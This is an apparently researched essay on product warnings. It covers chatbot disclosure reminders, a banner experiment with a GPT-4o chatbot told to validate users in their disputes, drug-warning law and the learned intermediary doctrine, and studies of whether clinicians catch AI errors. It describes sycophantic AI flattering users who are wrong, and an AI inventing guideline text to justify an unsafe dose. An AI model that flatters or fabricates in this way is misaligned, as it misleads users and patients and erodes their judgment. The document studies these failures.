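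Some evidence suggests that people open up to machines. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* quotes one reviewer who valued a "no judgement zone" and another who felt that talking to an AI spared friends and family a burden. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* reports that human-like features sometimes make people disclose less to a counselling chatbot. These findings explain why people talk to chatbots, but they don't show that a reminder that the chatbot is a machine makes anyone say more.

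In the closest test in the German data, students who believed that their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers, about 182 words in total compared with 198. Their words were just as personal, as measured by how often they referred to themselves, their emotions and other people, so they probably disclosed a little less overall. The result gives no sign that thinking about the machine encourages confession, though these students had only just met their partner and a long-term user might react differently.

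Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminders could cause distress. They point to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. For someone who already feels isolated, Laestadius said, a reminder may backfire by "making them feel even more alone". They warn that, in the most extreme case, a user might think about suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. This is a serious reason to design reminders carefully, but the message doesn't show that a reminder caused the wish, and one death isn't enough to estimate how often reminders do harm.

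The argument also has some internal tension. If users are always aware that the chatbot is a machine, a reminder should neither help nor hurt them. It can cause pain only if it makes a familiar fact more vivid, and a reminder that does this might also weaken an attachment, as Bores hopes. Perhaps a notice that doesn't bother a casual user upsets someone with no other company. In that case, an average effect close to zero could hide harm to a small group.

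The evidence about attached users doesn't settle how reminders affect them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 123 users of Replika, a companion app, in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited them from social media groups about companion chatbots, so they were probably unusually keen users, and a survey can't show whether closeness leads to dependence or the reverse. It does suggest that a careless reminder could do the most harm to the same users who have the most to gain from a well-made one.

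The wording matters too. Interviewed by Higley (2026) for *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo said New York's reminder tells users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". But Section 1702 requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, which is much less harsh to read in the middle of a painful conversation.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but want researchers to find out when chatbots should send them and when they should withhold them. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. A fixed timer triggers reminders both in a role-play about dragons and in a conversation about a bereavement. Letting the software choose when to send them would fix that, but it would miss some cases and raise false alarms, as crisis banners do.

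A useful trial would recruit people who already use a companion chatbot and randomly assign them to get reminders or no reminders for several weeks. This is feasible. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* mentions a trial that assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. Researchers would need to record distress and loneliness as well as time spent chatting, because reminders could reduce that time but make users more distressed and lonely.

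They should also test the two halves of California's reminder separately. "This chatbot is not human" is a statement of fact, while "take a break" is an instruction, and a company can see in its own records whether users follow it. Research on product labels gives some reason to expect more from the instruction, since instructions for safe use changed behaviour more than they changed opinions. But taking a break is harder for some people than for others. A teenager with friends downstairs can easily put the phone away for an hour, but a housebound widower may have no other company that evening.

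### Warning people about flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested both an AI disclosure and a warning about sycophancy in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the experiment with the permanent banner. They recruited people online who had been in a real dispute, such as one about excluding somebody or interfering in someone else's business. The 2,610 participants in the analysis each had a live, eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about their own dispute. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable.

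The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first saw no banner. The second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning with an extra sentence about "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

Afterwards participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how each banner changed the ratings compared with no banner, in standard deviations (d), with 95% confidence intervals for the last two rows.

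| | AI disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
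| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Participants probably already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they learned nothing from the banner. The result fits Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's doubts about telling users what they already know, but it doesn't count against disclosure where people are deceived.

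The two sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but did not reliably change how they judged their own behaviour or whether they wanted to make amends. For example, a woman who read the banner might trust the chatbot a little less but still believe that her sister should apologise first.

### How much the experiment rules out

"Did not reliably change" is a weaker claim than "made no difference". Before collecting the data, Ibrahim and colleagues registered d = 0.15 as the smallest effect they would count as meaningful, which is a demanding standard. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the banner would show more of the desired change than one who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless banner.

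Under the study's rule, a banner made no meaningful difference only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. An improvement is a positive change in willingness to repair or a negative change in the belief that one was right. Only two of the six intervals clearly pass. Both are for willingness to repair, where the intervals allow an improvement of at most 0.14 from the AI disclosure and 0.09 from the longest warning. The AI disclosure's interval for the belief that one was right extends to an improvement of 0.15 after rounding, so it is borderline. The other three intervals fail because they extend to improvements of between 0.17 and 0.20.

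The experiment therefore does not rule out a small benefit from the sycophancy warnings, particularly in making people less sure that they were right. The contrast in the paper's title is also less sharp on this measure than it sounds. The longest warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which are nearly the same, although only the first effect was statistically significant. The result for repair is more convincing, because the longest warning had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero even though it told people that this kind of agreement damages relationships.

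Everyone in the experiment used the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the flattery's influence a warning removed. An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues included a chatbot that didn't flatter, and found that people who talked to the flattering one were less willing to repair their conflicts. The effects of both warnings and flattery may differ outside such experiments. A commercial chatbot will usually flatter less consistently than one told to flatter, but people may talk to it for months instead of eight turns. Participants also reported only their intentions, and nobody checked who went on to apologise.

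Some evidence suggests that the result extends beyond private quarrels. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026), which found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions.

### Why people may follow a flatterer they distrust

One of three possible explanations Ibrahim and colleagues offer is that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings. Neither sycophancy warning made participants feel less understood, validated or cared for. Chan and Sengupta also found in 2010 that flattery between people can influence those who recognise it as insincere. This explanation fits the data best, although the experiment didn't test whether those feelings swayed people.

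Another possibility is that people accept the warning in general but don't apply it to themselves. Psychologists call a similar pattern the third-person effect, in which people agree that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The banner warns that the chatbot may agree with you "even when you are wrong", but people in a quarrel are especially likely to think this doesn't apply to them, since most believe they are right.

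The last explanation is that a warning makes people wrongly think they understand how the system works, which can make them rely on it more. The results offer little support for this. If it were the main effect, warned participants should have become more confident that they were right, but the estimates lean slightly the other way.

The explanations suggest different remedies. If people don't think a general warning applies to them, a more personal one might work better. A chatbot could point out that it has heard only one side of the story, which is true of almost every quarrel users bring to it and doesn't require them to admit being wrong. This experiment didn't test such a message. But if flattery works through feelings, even a personal warning may do little as long as the chatbot keeps taking the user's side in every reply.

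Ibrahim and colleagues favour changing the chatbot's replies. A model could bring in other people's perspectives, or ask questions that help users think the situation through before it validates anything. A woman who asked whether she was right to leave her sister off a guest list might then have to consider what her sister would say happened. Like making a drain cleaner milder, this changes the product instead of adding a warning, and the user only has to answer the chatbot's questions.

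The warnings may still help by making people less inclined to come back. Participants who saw either sycophancy warning said they were less likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. Somebody who takes every argument to a flattering chatbot would benefit from going less often, even if each conversation remained just as persuasive. But this would also reduce use of the company's product, so companies have little reason to add such a warning unless a law requires it.

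## How drug warnings travel through doctors

The warnings examined so far go to the person using the product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of prescription drugs in the United States mostly warn the prescribing doctor instead. A doctor can understand a technical warning that would confuse most patients, and can decline to prescribe the drug. But this also puts another person between the manufacturer and the patient, and doctors can overlook, forget or discount a warning just as patients do.

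### How the rule developed

Chief Justice Davis (2007), in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, traces the first ruling of this kind to a New York court in 1948. A thirteen-month-old child had died after receiving more than the recommended dose of a prescription suppository, and the lawsuit accused the maker of giving too little information about the drug. The court dismissed the case. It conceded that the accusation would have been sufficient if the public could buy the drug without a prescription, but it saw no reason to expect that a doctor who relied on the maker's information would prescribe the drug without knowing what that information was.

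The doctrine got its name in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966). Sterling's drug caused blindness in a small percentage of users, including Maxine Cornish, who argued that the company should have told doctors to monitor their patients for this side effect. The federal appeals court called the doctor "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". It reasoned that doctors who knew about the side effect and its symptoms had an excellent chance of preventing the injury, particularly if it developed slowly. Cornish won because a jury could find that Sterling had known of the danger and failed to warn her doctor.

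Judge John Minor Wisdom gave a fuller explanation in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), which Justice O'Hern (1999) quotes at length in *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*. Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, so somebody has to weigh a drug's benefits and dangers for each patient. The doctor can do this because he knows both the drug and the patient. Makers of over-the-counter drugs must warn the buyer because nobody makes that judgment for the buyer.

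The American Law Institute's restatements of the law guide many US courts. Under section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a drug maker must give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient, even if the provider is a licensed doctor.

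In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Justice Groban (2024) explains that a patient can sue the maker if it gave the doctor an inadequate warning, but has a claim only against the doctor if the warning was adequate and the doctor didn't pass it on. Courts enforce the doctor's duty through malpractice and informed consent law, as Etkin and Joralemon note. A maker can therefore satisfy its legal duty even if the patient never hears about the risk.

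### Why warn the doctor

Davis lists five common justifications for the doctrine. Doctors use their professional judgment to choose the drug, patients rely on that judgment, and doctors are best placed to explain the risks. Drug makers would have difficulty reaching patients, and direct warnings might interfere with the doctor-patient relationship.

The strongest reasons for warning patients through their doctors concern what the doctor knows and controls. Suppose a patient who takes verapamil needs Paxlovid. A leaflet would have to list every drug that interacts with Paxlovid, and she would have to recognise her own among them. A doctor with her records has to check only the drugs she takes. The doctor can also assess how serious her risk is and prescribe something else, and she can't get Paxlovid without a prescription.

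The court in an older California case also reasoned that patients given all the technical information might refuse a drug they needed and endanger their lives. Warnings can likewise frighten people away from a chatbot's correct answers, but the danger of scaring patients is a better reason to explain risks clearly than to leave them uninformed. The difficulty of reaching patients is now a weak reason to warn only doctors. Pharmacists used to dispense most drugs from bulk containers, without the maker's leaflet, but drug companies now reach millions of people through television and the internet.

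### When courts have required more

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass vaccination clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within 30 days he showed symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. A report by the US Surgeon General had put the vaccine's overall risk at less than one case of polio per million doses, with a greater risk for adults. Wyeth, the maker, had included extracts from the report in a leaflet with each 100-dose bottle.

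In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a pharmacist ran the vaccination clinic because the town had no doctor. He didn't read the vaccine's leaflet. Wyeth's salesman, who helped organise the campaign, knew about the risk but didn't tell him, and neither did the local medical society. Judge Merrill held that Wyeth had a duty to make sure the warning reached the people taking the vaccine, because nobody at the clinic was weighing the risk for each of them.

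Wyeth argued that such a small risk could not have changed Davis's mind. But the Surgeon General had forecast only about 0.9 cases of natural polio per million people over 20 for 1962, so the court reckoned that Davis was about as likely to get polio from the vaccine as he was without it. Merrill concluded that Davis had a real choice and should have been told about it.

In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (Justice Abrams, 1985), the Massachusetts court required a maker of birth control pills to warn users directly. The case concerned a woman whose pills had allegedly caused a stroke. According to O'Hern's summary, the court reasoned that women often choose the pill themselves and may see the doctor about it only once a year, so the doctor has less influence over the decision and few chances to answer questions or notice early symptoms.

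*Perez* concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted as six capsules under the skin of a woman's arm. The women who sued Wyeth alleged that the company had advertised Norplant on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*, praising its convenience without mentioning any dangers. They cited a study in which 33% of women had difficulty with removal and 40% had pain.

The New Jersey court held that a company that advertises a drug to patients can't rely entirely on doctors to warn them. Advertising encourages patients to take part in choosing a drug and shows that the company can reach them. O'Hern also doubted that doctors were passing warnings on. In a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects. If Wyeth had informed doctors and not advertised to patients, however, it would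 have owed the patients no separate warning. Courts also presume that an advertiser's warnings are adequate if they comply with FDA rules, although patients can challenge that presumption.

O'Hern quotes research suggesting that the advice to "see your doctor" can mislead consumers, who often take it as reassurance that their condition is treatable rather than as a sign that the drug has risks they need to watch for.

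West Virginia's highest court went further in *Karl* and rejected the doctrine altogether. In May 1999, Nancy Gellner's doctor prescribed her cisapride (Propulsid), a digestive drug, and she died suddenly on the third day after starting it. The maker, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, said that her other illnesses and medicines made the drug unsuitable for her, and that it had warned the doctor adequately. The doctor said the warnings were inadequate.

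Davis considered the doctrine outdated. Drug companies had increased their spending on consumer advertising from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001. The doctrine also needed so many exceptions that she preferred to apply the ordinary duty to warn and let juries divide responsibility between doctors and drug makers. Justice Albright (2007) dissented, calling the majority "exceptionally shortsighted" for deciding that the doctrine had completely outlived its purpose.

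Davis's argument is persuasive about reaching patients but weaker about explaining risks to them. A company can advertise a heartburn remedy in 30 seconds but may need longer to explain a dangerous heart rhythm. But a patient can check a short list of forbidden medicines against the bottles in her cupboard, which a doctor can't do without knowing what other doctors prescribed. The best reason to warn patients is that they can provide a second check on the doctor, though it is difficult to get them to read the warning.

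### Where the law stands now

West Virginia's legislature restored the doctrine in 2016. *West Virginia Code §55-7-30* now requires people who sue over an inadequate drug warning to prove, among other things, that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers who could have reduced the risk. Bexis (2026), who writes on a blog about drug and device law, finds support for the doctrine in every state, including 37 where the highest court or a statute has adopted it. The court in *Karl* counted only 22 states, partly because it excluded lower-court rulings and federal courts' predictions of what state courts would decide. In Bexis's longer list, which has slightly different totals, the law in several states still rests on such predictions.

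Washington State rejected New Jersey's exception for advertised drugs in *Dearinger v. Eli Lilly and Company*, where Justice Owens (2022) found that no other state had adopted it. David Dearinger had a stroke less than two hours after taking Cialis, an erectile dysfunction drug, and argued that advertising had weakened doctors' role. Owens answered that state law still requires doctors to exercise independent judgment. Medical journal articles suggesting that advertising affects what doctors prescribe did not persuade the court. But a legal duty to exercise judgment is weak evidence that busy doctors always do so.

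The case then returned to the federal courts, as the law firm Hollingsworth LLP describes in *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026). The pill that Dearinger took before his stroke in 2018 came from a prescription his urologist had written in 2007. The urologist testified that a stronger warning would not have changed his decision. Dearinger's primary care doctor, who had more recently prescribed a lower dose, said he would not have given Cialis to someone with Dearinger's family history if he had received the proposed warning. In March 2026 the appeals court ruled that the primary care doctor's testimony didn't matter, because a drug maker has a duty to warn only the doctor who prescribed the pill in question. Hollingsworth LLP considers this good policy, since the prescriber is best placed to weigh the risks. But in this case the doctor treating Dearinger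 at the time was better placed to tell him to throw away the old pills.

California gives more weight to the patient's own decision. In *Himes*, a woman said that electroconvulsive therapy had caused permanent memory loss and brain damage, and that the device's maker had not warned her doctor about these risks. The doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a warning. The court held that she could still prove that the missing warning caused her injury by showing that the doctor would have passed it on and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. The court did not decide whether her claim would fail if, as the maker's lawyer claimed, the doctor had never read anything the company sent him.

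### Whether doctors act on warnings

One of the clearest tests of warning doctors involved cisapride, the drug in *Karl*. It could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, especially in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the label's warnings against prescribing it to these people, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared medical and pharmacy records from three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another, and from 60% to 58% at the third.

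Some of these doctors may have known about the warning and judged that a particular patient needed cisapride, but this is unlikely to explain why more than half the users at one site had a listed reason not to take it. Comparing two years can't separate the effect of the warning from other changes, but there was hardly any improvement to explain. The company ended general sales of the drug in the United States in 2000.

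Warnings about troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver, had more effect, but only on some of the testing the FDA recommended. The FDA repeatedly strengthened its advice to test patients' liver enzymes before treatment and regularly during it. Graham and colleagues (2001) examined the records of about 7,600 patients. The share tested before starting the drug rose from 15% before the advice to 45% after four rounds of FDA action. Fewer than 5% had received all the recommended tests by their third month of continuous use.

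Ordering one test while writing a prescription takes a doctor little effort, but monthly testing depends on the patient coming back, the laboratory sending the result and somebody noticing if it doesn't arrive. The warnings therefore improved testing at the time of prescription more than monthly testing, as research on how effort affects compliance would predict.

A doctor may receive a warning letter months before seeing a patient it applies to. Electronic prescribing systems avoid this delay by showing an alert while the doctor is ordering the drug. But doctors dismiss most of these alerts. Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and found an override rate of about 90%.

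Doctors sometimes have good reason to override an alert. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied more than 157,000 alerts in outpatient clinics, of which doctors overrode 53%. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged about half appropriate. For example, a system may warn about a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly overrode about a quarter of all alerts. That is about half the overall override rate, but it still leaves many patients at risk.

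The frequent unnecessary alerts also make the important ones easier to miss. Like the students who saw the same app warning every day, doctors can get used to dismissing alerts without reading them, in which case their expertise doesn't help.

### The antidepressant warning

Doctors do respond to some warnings, and those warnings can also do harm. In October 2004 the FDA ordered makers of antidepressants to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents. The agency had pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking antidepressants showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults.

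The FDA told doctors to weigh this risk against the patient's need for treatment and to watch patients closely, especially in the first weeks. It did not tell them to stop prescribing. Morrato and colleagues (2008) found that fewer than 5% of patients saw a health-care provider as often as the FDA recommended, and that this did not improve after the warning.

Antidepressant treatment did change after the warnings. Lu and colleagues (2014) used records from 11 US health plans to project antidepressant use from earlier trends, then compared the projection with actual use after the warnings and the heavy news coverage of them. By the second year, use was 31% below the projection among adolescents, 24% among young adults and 15% among older adults, who were not the subject of the warnings.

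Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose 22% above the projection among adolescents and 34% among young adults. This was about two extra cases per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change measurably. Lu and colleagues concluded that the warnings may have discouraged treatment and so led to more suicide attempts.

Barber and colleagues (2014) disputed the second half of that conclusion. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts because they can be accidental, and because many people who harm themselves use painkillers or other methods. Other national data on self-harm did not show the same rise. Lu and colleagues replied that they could not count attempts directly because their records often failed to state whether an injury was deliberate. This limitation explains why they used a substitute measure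 but doesn't make that measure more accurate.

Studies of suicide deaths have had problems with timing. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) reported that suicides among young Americans rose 14% between 2003 and 2004 and linked the rise to falling prescriptions. Critics replied that prescriptions barely fell in 2004 and dropped mainly in 2005, after the boxed warning. Lu and colleagues (2020) projected earlier suicide trends forward and estimated nearly 6,000 additional deaths among people aged 10 to 24 between 2005 and 2010. That estimate is valid only if the earlier trends would have continued without the warning. It would also include the effect of anything else that raised suicides in those years, such as the 2008 recession.

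A 2024 review by Soumerai and colleagues gives the most support to the view that the warning did harm. They found 34 relevant studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs, most of which tracked trends before and after the warning. Depression visits, diagnoses and treatment fell, while drug poisonings and suicides rose. They argue that so many abrupt changes for the worse are unlikely to be a coincidence. But some of the reviewers had written some of the studies, and similar studies can share a weakness. Strong trend studies can rule out a gradual change that began before the warning, but not the effect of another event at about the same time as the warning.

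The fall in treatment is well established. The claim that it increased self-harm is plausible but unproven, and the number of deaths is especially uncertain. Some patients who went without antidepressants may have avoided side effects or received psychotherapy, although the decline in diagnoses and visits suggests that many got less care of any kind.

Parents also heard about the danger on the news, and some may have refused treatment before a doctor could explain it, so this case does not isolate the effect of warning through doctors. The FDA asked for closer monitoring, but the main result was less treatment. Many clinics did not have time for weekly appointments, and the easiest response for doctors was not to prescribe.

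### Leaflets and restricted programmes

The FDA has tried to cover some of the gaps by also warning patients. For drugs with serious risks, pharmacists must often hand out a Medication Guide, a leaflet in question-and-answer form. Wolf and colleagues (2006) found that many of the guides were too difficult for people with limited reading skills, and that only 23% of the patients they interviewed had looked at one. The leaflets give patients a chance to catch a doctor's mistake, but they help little when most patients don't read them.

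For a few drugs, regulators now require a safety step before patients can get the drug, instead of relying on anyone to remember a warning. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. When it reached the US market in 1990, patients could get their next supply only after a blood test. Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) reported that 382 of the first 99,502 patients developed the blood disorder and 12 died. Based on earlier rates, they would have expected 995 cases and 149 deaths.

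Those expected figures may be too high, because doctors had also become better at treating the disorder. Still, the difference is large, and it is easy to see how the programme helped. The blood test could reveal the problem before the patient became seriously ill, and the pharmacist would not supply more of the drug without a test result. But patients who missed a test could lose an effective treatment, and some doctors avoided prescribing clozapine altogether because of the requirement. In 2025 the FDA ended the mandatory programme but continued to recommend the blood tests.

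Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, has been harder to control. Under the iPLEDGE programme, which began in 2006, patients who could become pregnant need two negative pregnancy tests before they start. They must then take a test every month, use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence, and answer questions about the risks. The pharmacist can't dispense the drug until the system confirms that the patient and doctor have completed these steps.

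Shin and colleagues (2011) compared iPLEDGE with the previous programme, in which doctors put a sticker on the prescription to show that the patient had met the requirements. In one large health system, pregnancies fell from 3.11 to 2.67 per 1,000 courses of treatment. There were only 29 pregnancies in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also can't show how iPLEDGE compares with having no programme, because the older one already required pregnancy tests.

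A later analysis of reports to the FDA counted 768 pregnancies among isotretinoin users in 2006, and between 218 and 310 a year from 2011 onwards. The new programme probably made doctors more likely to report pregnancies in its first year, so this more encouraging trend may partly reflect changes in reporting. The reports also don't show how many people were taking the drug.

The difference between the two drugs comes partly from what the tests can do. Blood tests for patients on clozapine detect an injury while there is still time to limit it. A pregnancy test can keep someone who is already pregnant from getting another month of isotretinoin, but it can't prevent a pregnancy that begins two weeks later. To prevent those pregnancies, the programme still depends on patients using contraception, which nobody at the pharmacy can check.

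In a randomised trial, Strom and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,981 clinicians either to normal practice or to a computer system that nearly blocked them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians could override the block only by contacting a pharmacist. After an alert, 57% of those who met the block did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% of the others. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

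Restrictions need testing as much as warnings do. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 49 FDA programmes for managing drug risks, ranging from leaflets to restrictions on access, and found that only seven had met all their goals. Many lacked the data to show whether they were working. A failure in a restricted programme can also affect everyone enrolled at once. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and doctors couldn't log in, and some patients had to interrupt their treatment.

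### Five conditions for using an intermediary

These cases suggest five conditions for sending a warning through another person. The first is that the intermediary must control the user's access to the product. A prescriber does, because the patient can't lawfully get the drug without a prescription. A relative or another doctor who might hear about the drug later can give advice but can't prevent the patient from starting it.

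The intermediary must also understand the risk better than the user. This is the main advantage of warning a doctor about a complicated drug, and it is lost if the doctor hasn't read the warning. The pharmacist in West Yellowstone probably could have understood Wyeth's leaflet, but he knew no more about the danger than the people he vaccinated.

Doctors need to know the patient as well as the drug. A cardiologist may know every danger of cisapride and still prescribe it to someone it could harm if her records omit an antibiotic that another clinic prescribed. In a mass vaccination campaign, staff don't have time to learn much about each patient. Warning patients directly is then more useful, because they may know things about themselves that the staff don't.

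Even a well-informed doctor can protect a patient only if there is time to act. The court in Sterling was hopeful that doctors could prevent blindness because it developed slowly and had early symptoms. A doctor who sees a patient once a year has little chance of catching a sudden stroke, and Dearinger's urologist had no practical control over an 11-year-old pill in a bathroom cabinet. The clozapine programme gave doctors a chance to act by requiring a test before each new supply.

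Finally, the intermediary must accept the duty to pass warnings on. Doctors know that prescribing includes explaining risks, and courts can hold them responsible if they don't. That gives them a reason to do it, although the FDA's patient survey shows that they often fail to. Accepting the duty also requires enough time and money to carry it out. A clinic told to see every young patient weekly can't fully accept that duty if it has no free appointments.

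Cisapride nearly met all five conditions, because its prescribers controlled access, had medical training, saw their patients and were legally responsible for them. Many still prescribed it to patients who should not have taken it. The conditions can identify a suitable person to warn, but whoever sends the warning still has to check whether that person acts on it.

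## When clinicians can carry warnings about AI

Whether a clinician can pass on warnings about AI depends on who is using it. Etkin and Joralemon distinguish two situations. In one, a clinician uses the AI, perhaps as part of a medical records system that suggests doses, and decides what to do with its suggestions. In the other, a patient asks a chatbot directly. The conditions that make a doctor a suitable person to warn about a drug mostly hold in the first situation but mostly fail in the second.

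### AI used by the clinician

A doctor who uses AI still controls the prescription, has the patient's records and is legally responsible for the decision. She also sees the AI's suggestion before the patient receives anything, so she can reject it. Etkin and Joralemon think that the learned intermediary doctrine may therefore still protect the AI's developer from failure-to-warn claims.

The doctor may not understand the risk, however. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) argues that courts may put too much faith in physicians' expertise and the FDA's oversight of AI devices, and so deny compensation to injured patients. Etkin and Joralemon cite the article for the objection that a doctor can't meaningfully act as an intermediary when she can't see how the system reached its answer.

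Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, adds that doctors may struggle to detect a fluent fabrication. In a hypothetical example, a hospital's AI recommends the full dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function, and makes up guideline text to justify it. The busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed. The drug's label calls for half that dose when a patient meets at least two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three.

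The FDA exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that the professional using it can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Xu doubts that generative AI can meet this condition. A model's explanation is more generated text, not a record of how it reached its answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a doctor can discover either problem only by checking the sources.

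Hidden reasoning is the weaker of these objections. Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have measured their effects and labels list who is at risk. The doctor in Xu's example could also have caught the error without knowing anything about the model, by checking three facts against the label. But a general warning that the AI can invent guidelines would not have helped her decide which statement to check. If she had to check them all, the software would save her little time.

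### Whether clinicians catch the errors

In the trial of doctors with 20 hours of AI training, planted errors lowered diagnostic reasoning scores even though the course had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who got wrong suggestions in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free suggestions. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

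Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Real products may be wrong much less often, so these figures don't predict how many patients would be harmed.

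Citations should make errors easier to catch, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how they responded when the AI's answer could have improved or worsened theirs.

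| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so an unusually persuasive wrong answer may have both changed their minds and made its sources look better. Even so, in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to back the AI, physicians abandoned a correct answer they had committed to beforehand, although committing first ought to encourage independent thinking.

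Clinicians do better when they have something reliable to compare the AI's output with. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice what is missing.

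An AI's explanations are a poor substitute for an independent record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check. A developer that wants doctors to catch dosing errors could therefore show the patient's age, weight and kidney results beside the relevant lines of the drug label. Ordinary software could also apply the three apixaban criteria and flag a mismatch. This would protect the patient more reliably than reminding the doctor that AI can be wrong.

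### AI that advises the patient

When a patient asks a chatbot about a medicine at home, there is no clinician to receive a warning or stop her from acting on the answer. Etkin and Joralemon conclude that the usual reason for shielding the manufacturer then no longer applies and the manufacturer must warn the user directly, as courts have held for other products that reach patients without an intermediary. They consider it unsettled which legal theory would make an AI developer liable.

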